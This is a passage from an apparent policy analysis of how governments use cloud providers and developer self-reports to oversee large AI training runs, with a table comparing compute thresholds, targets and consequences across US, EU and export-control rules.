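Rules written for AI face the same limits on what a provider can see, because those limits come from the cloud business itself. A regulator can work around them by basing the trigger on the amount of computing, as Egan and Heim did, but some customers above the threshold will not be training anything. It can also ask the developer, who knows far more but may have a reason to lie. Combining the two would be stronger than either alone, since a provider's billing records could show that a developer had used much more computing than it reported. Order 14110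 provided for both kinds of report, but it had only American developers report on themselves and had cloud providers report only on foreign customers.

Nearly all of these rules still rely on size, which is a poor guide to danger. The EU handles this best so far, because the Commission can extend its rules to a capable model below the threshold, but only after it learns of the model.

| Design | Threshold | Target | What the responsible party knows | Consequence |
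|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed cloud rule, January 2024 | Left to later technical conditions; 10^26 operations plus a large cluster in the interim | Foreign customers of US providers | Provider knows the contract and chip use, but not the model's abilities | Report to Commerce; no power to stop lawful training |
| KYC for large AI customers, October 2023 | Total computing at about GPT-4's level | Very large cloud customers | Provider knows chip-hours and can ask about owners, funding and purpose | Report if high-risk; service can end |
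| SB 1047 cluster duties, vetoed 2024 | Enough computing to train a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Customers of large clusters, American or foreign | Operator knows capacity and has to assess intent | Records available to the state; ability to shut down training |
| Developer reports, September 2024 | 10^26 operations, or a cluster above 10^20 a second | US developers and cluster owners | Developer knows its plans and test results | Quarterly notices and follow-up questions |
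| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Developers offering models in the EU | Developer knows its model | Safety duties, fines and possible withdrawal from the market |
| Export guidance, May 2025 | None | Training for barred military or weapons uses | Exporter seldom knows what a model is for | Licence may be necessary |
| Chip licences for China, January 2026 | Limits on shipments, none on training | Barred remote users | Chinese recipient knows its customers | Recipient must keep barred users out |
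| Remote access rule, November 2026 | 12 million units of processing performance, or about 750 of the chips assumed here | Companies with headquarters or a parent in China and other listed countries | Exporter and data centre can investigate ownership | No chips or continued service without a licence |
| Remote Access Security Act, passed by the House | None | Foreign users whose access could pose a serious risk | Depends on later regulations | Commerce could require licences and impose penalties |
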